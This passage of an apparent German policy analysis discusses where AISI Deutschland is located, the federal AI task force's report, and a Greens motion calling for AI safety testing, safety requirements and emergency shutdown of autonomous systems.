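Several cities wanted the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich and the Saarland for Saarbrücken, while individual members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Bonn would have had the advantage that the BSI has its headquarters there.

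Saarbrücken made the most determined bid to host the institute. It has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck Institutes and a university known for computer science, and both the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur have branch offices there. Anke Rehlinger, the head of the Saarland's government, offered to help with the institute's rent for a time. The state hoped the institute would support its change from an old industrial region to a technology centre.

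The BMDS, the BMI and the Chancellery chose Berlin, probably to keep the institute close to the government. Saarland's economics minister said he would have preferred a single decision for the whole institute, based strictly on its needs. He said his state would try again in the second phase.

Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase too. They expect the institute to advise several ministries, sometimes at short notice and with classified documents. They note that the federal government moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. Berlin also has many AI companies and may appeal more to foreign recruits.

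The argument is convincing when applied to the people who advise ministers. It applies less to the testers, who could run a simulated town hall network from anywhere. If the institute grows to 200 people, a laboratory in Saarbrücken could work closely with CISPA. For a team of 20 or 30, a second office would mostly take up time.

### What the politicians want next

On 2 November, the government was due to present the final report of its AI task force, which the National Security Council had set up in the summer. The government expects the next 12 to 18 months to determine whether Germany can keep up in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'* (2026). The report contains 18 measures. Germany is to secure access to the world's leading models and strengthen European alternatives, working more closely with France and Canada, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung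 legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026).

Neither news agency mentions a role for AISI Deutschland in this plan. The omission is a little surprising, because the institute also needs access to models. It wants them unfinished, before release and without their safeguards, while a German car maker wants a finished model that works reliably and that nobody suddenly switches off. The government could negotiate both kinds of access in the same talks, and the promise of German customers might give it some influence over developers that a small institute lacks on its own.

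On 13 November, the Bundestag debated the Greens' motion on AI safety for the first time. The Greens want the government to develop AISI Deutschland into a powerful and independent testing body and to give the BSI more staff, money and equipment, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

Much of the motion concerns rules for developers. The Greens want binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for AI that improves itself or other AI, and want the government to examine how to interrupt and safely switch off such systems in an emergency. Developers would have to investigate serious incidents and make them public, and both the companies and their managers would be liable. The Greens also call for common international standards, emergency plans for authorities and companies, and clear information for the public.

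The government agrees with part of this. In its October answers, it said it wanted to expand the institute so that Germany could assess powerful models independently, and to develop common safety standards and reliable test methods. The main disagreement over the institute is about speed, since the government wants to proceed step by step and has not committed to a size or a date.

The two sides may also mean different things by "independent". The government seems to mean that Germany should not have to rely on reports from developers and foreign institutes. An independent testing body would also need some freedom from the ministries that fund it, which a larger BSI would not have.

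The Bundestag referred the motion to its committees, with the digital committee in charge. Opposition motions rarely win a majority, so the committee is unlikely to recommend this one. Committee members can still use the discussion to ask the government when the institute will get a head and a budget.
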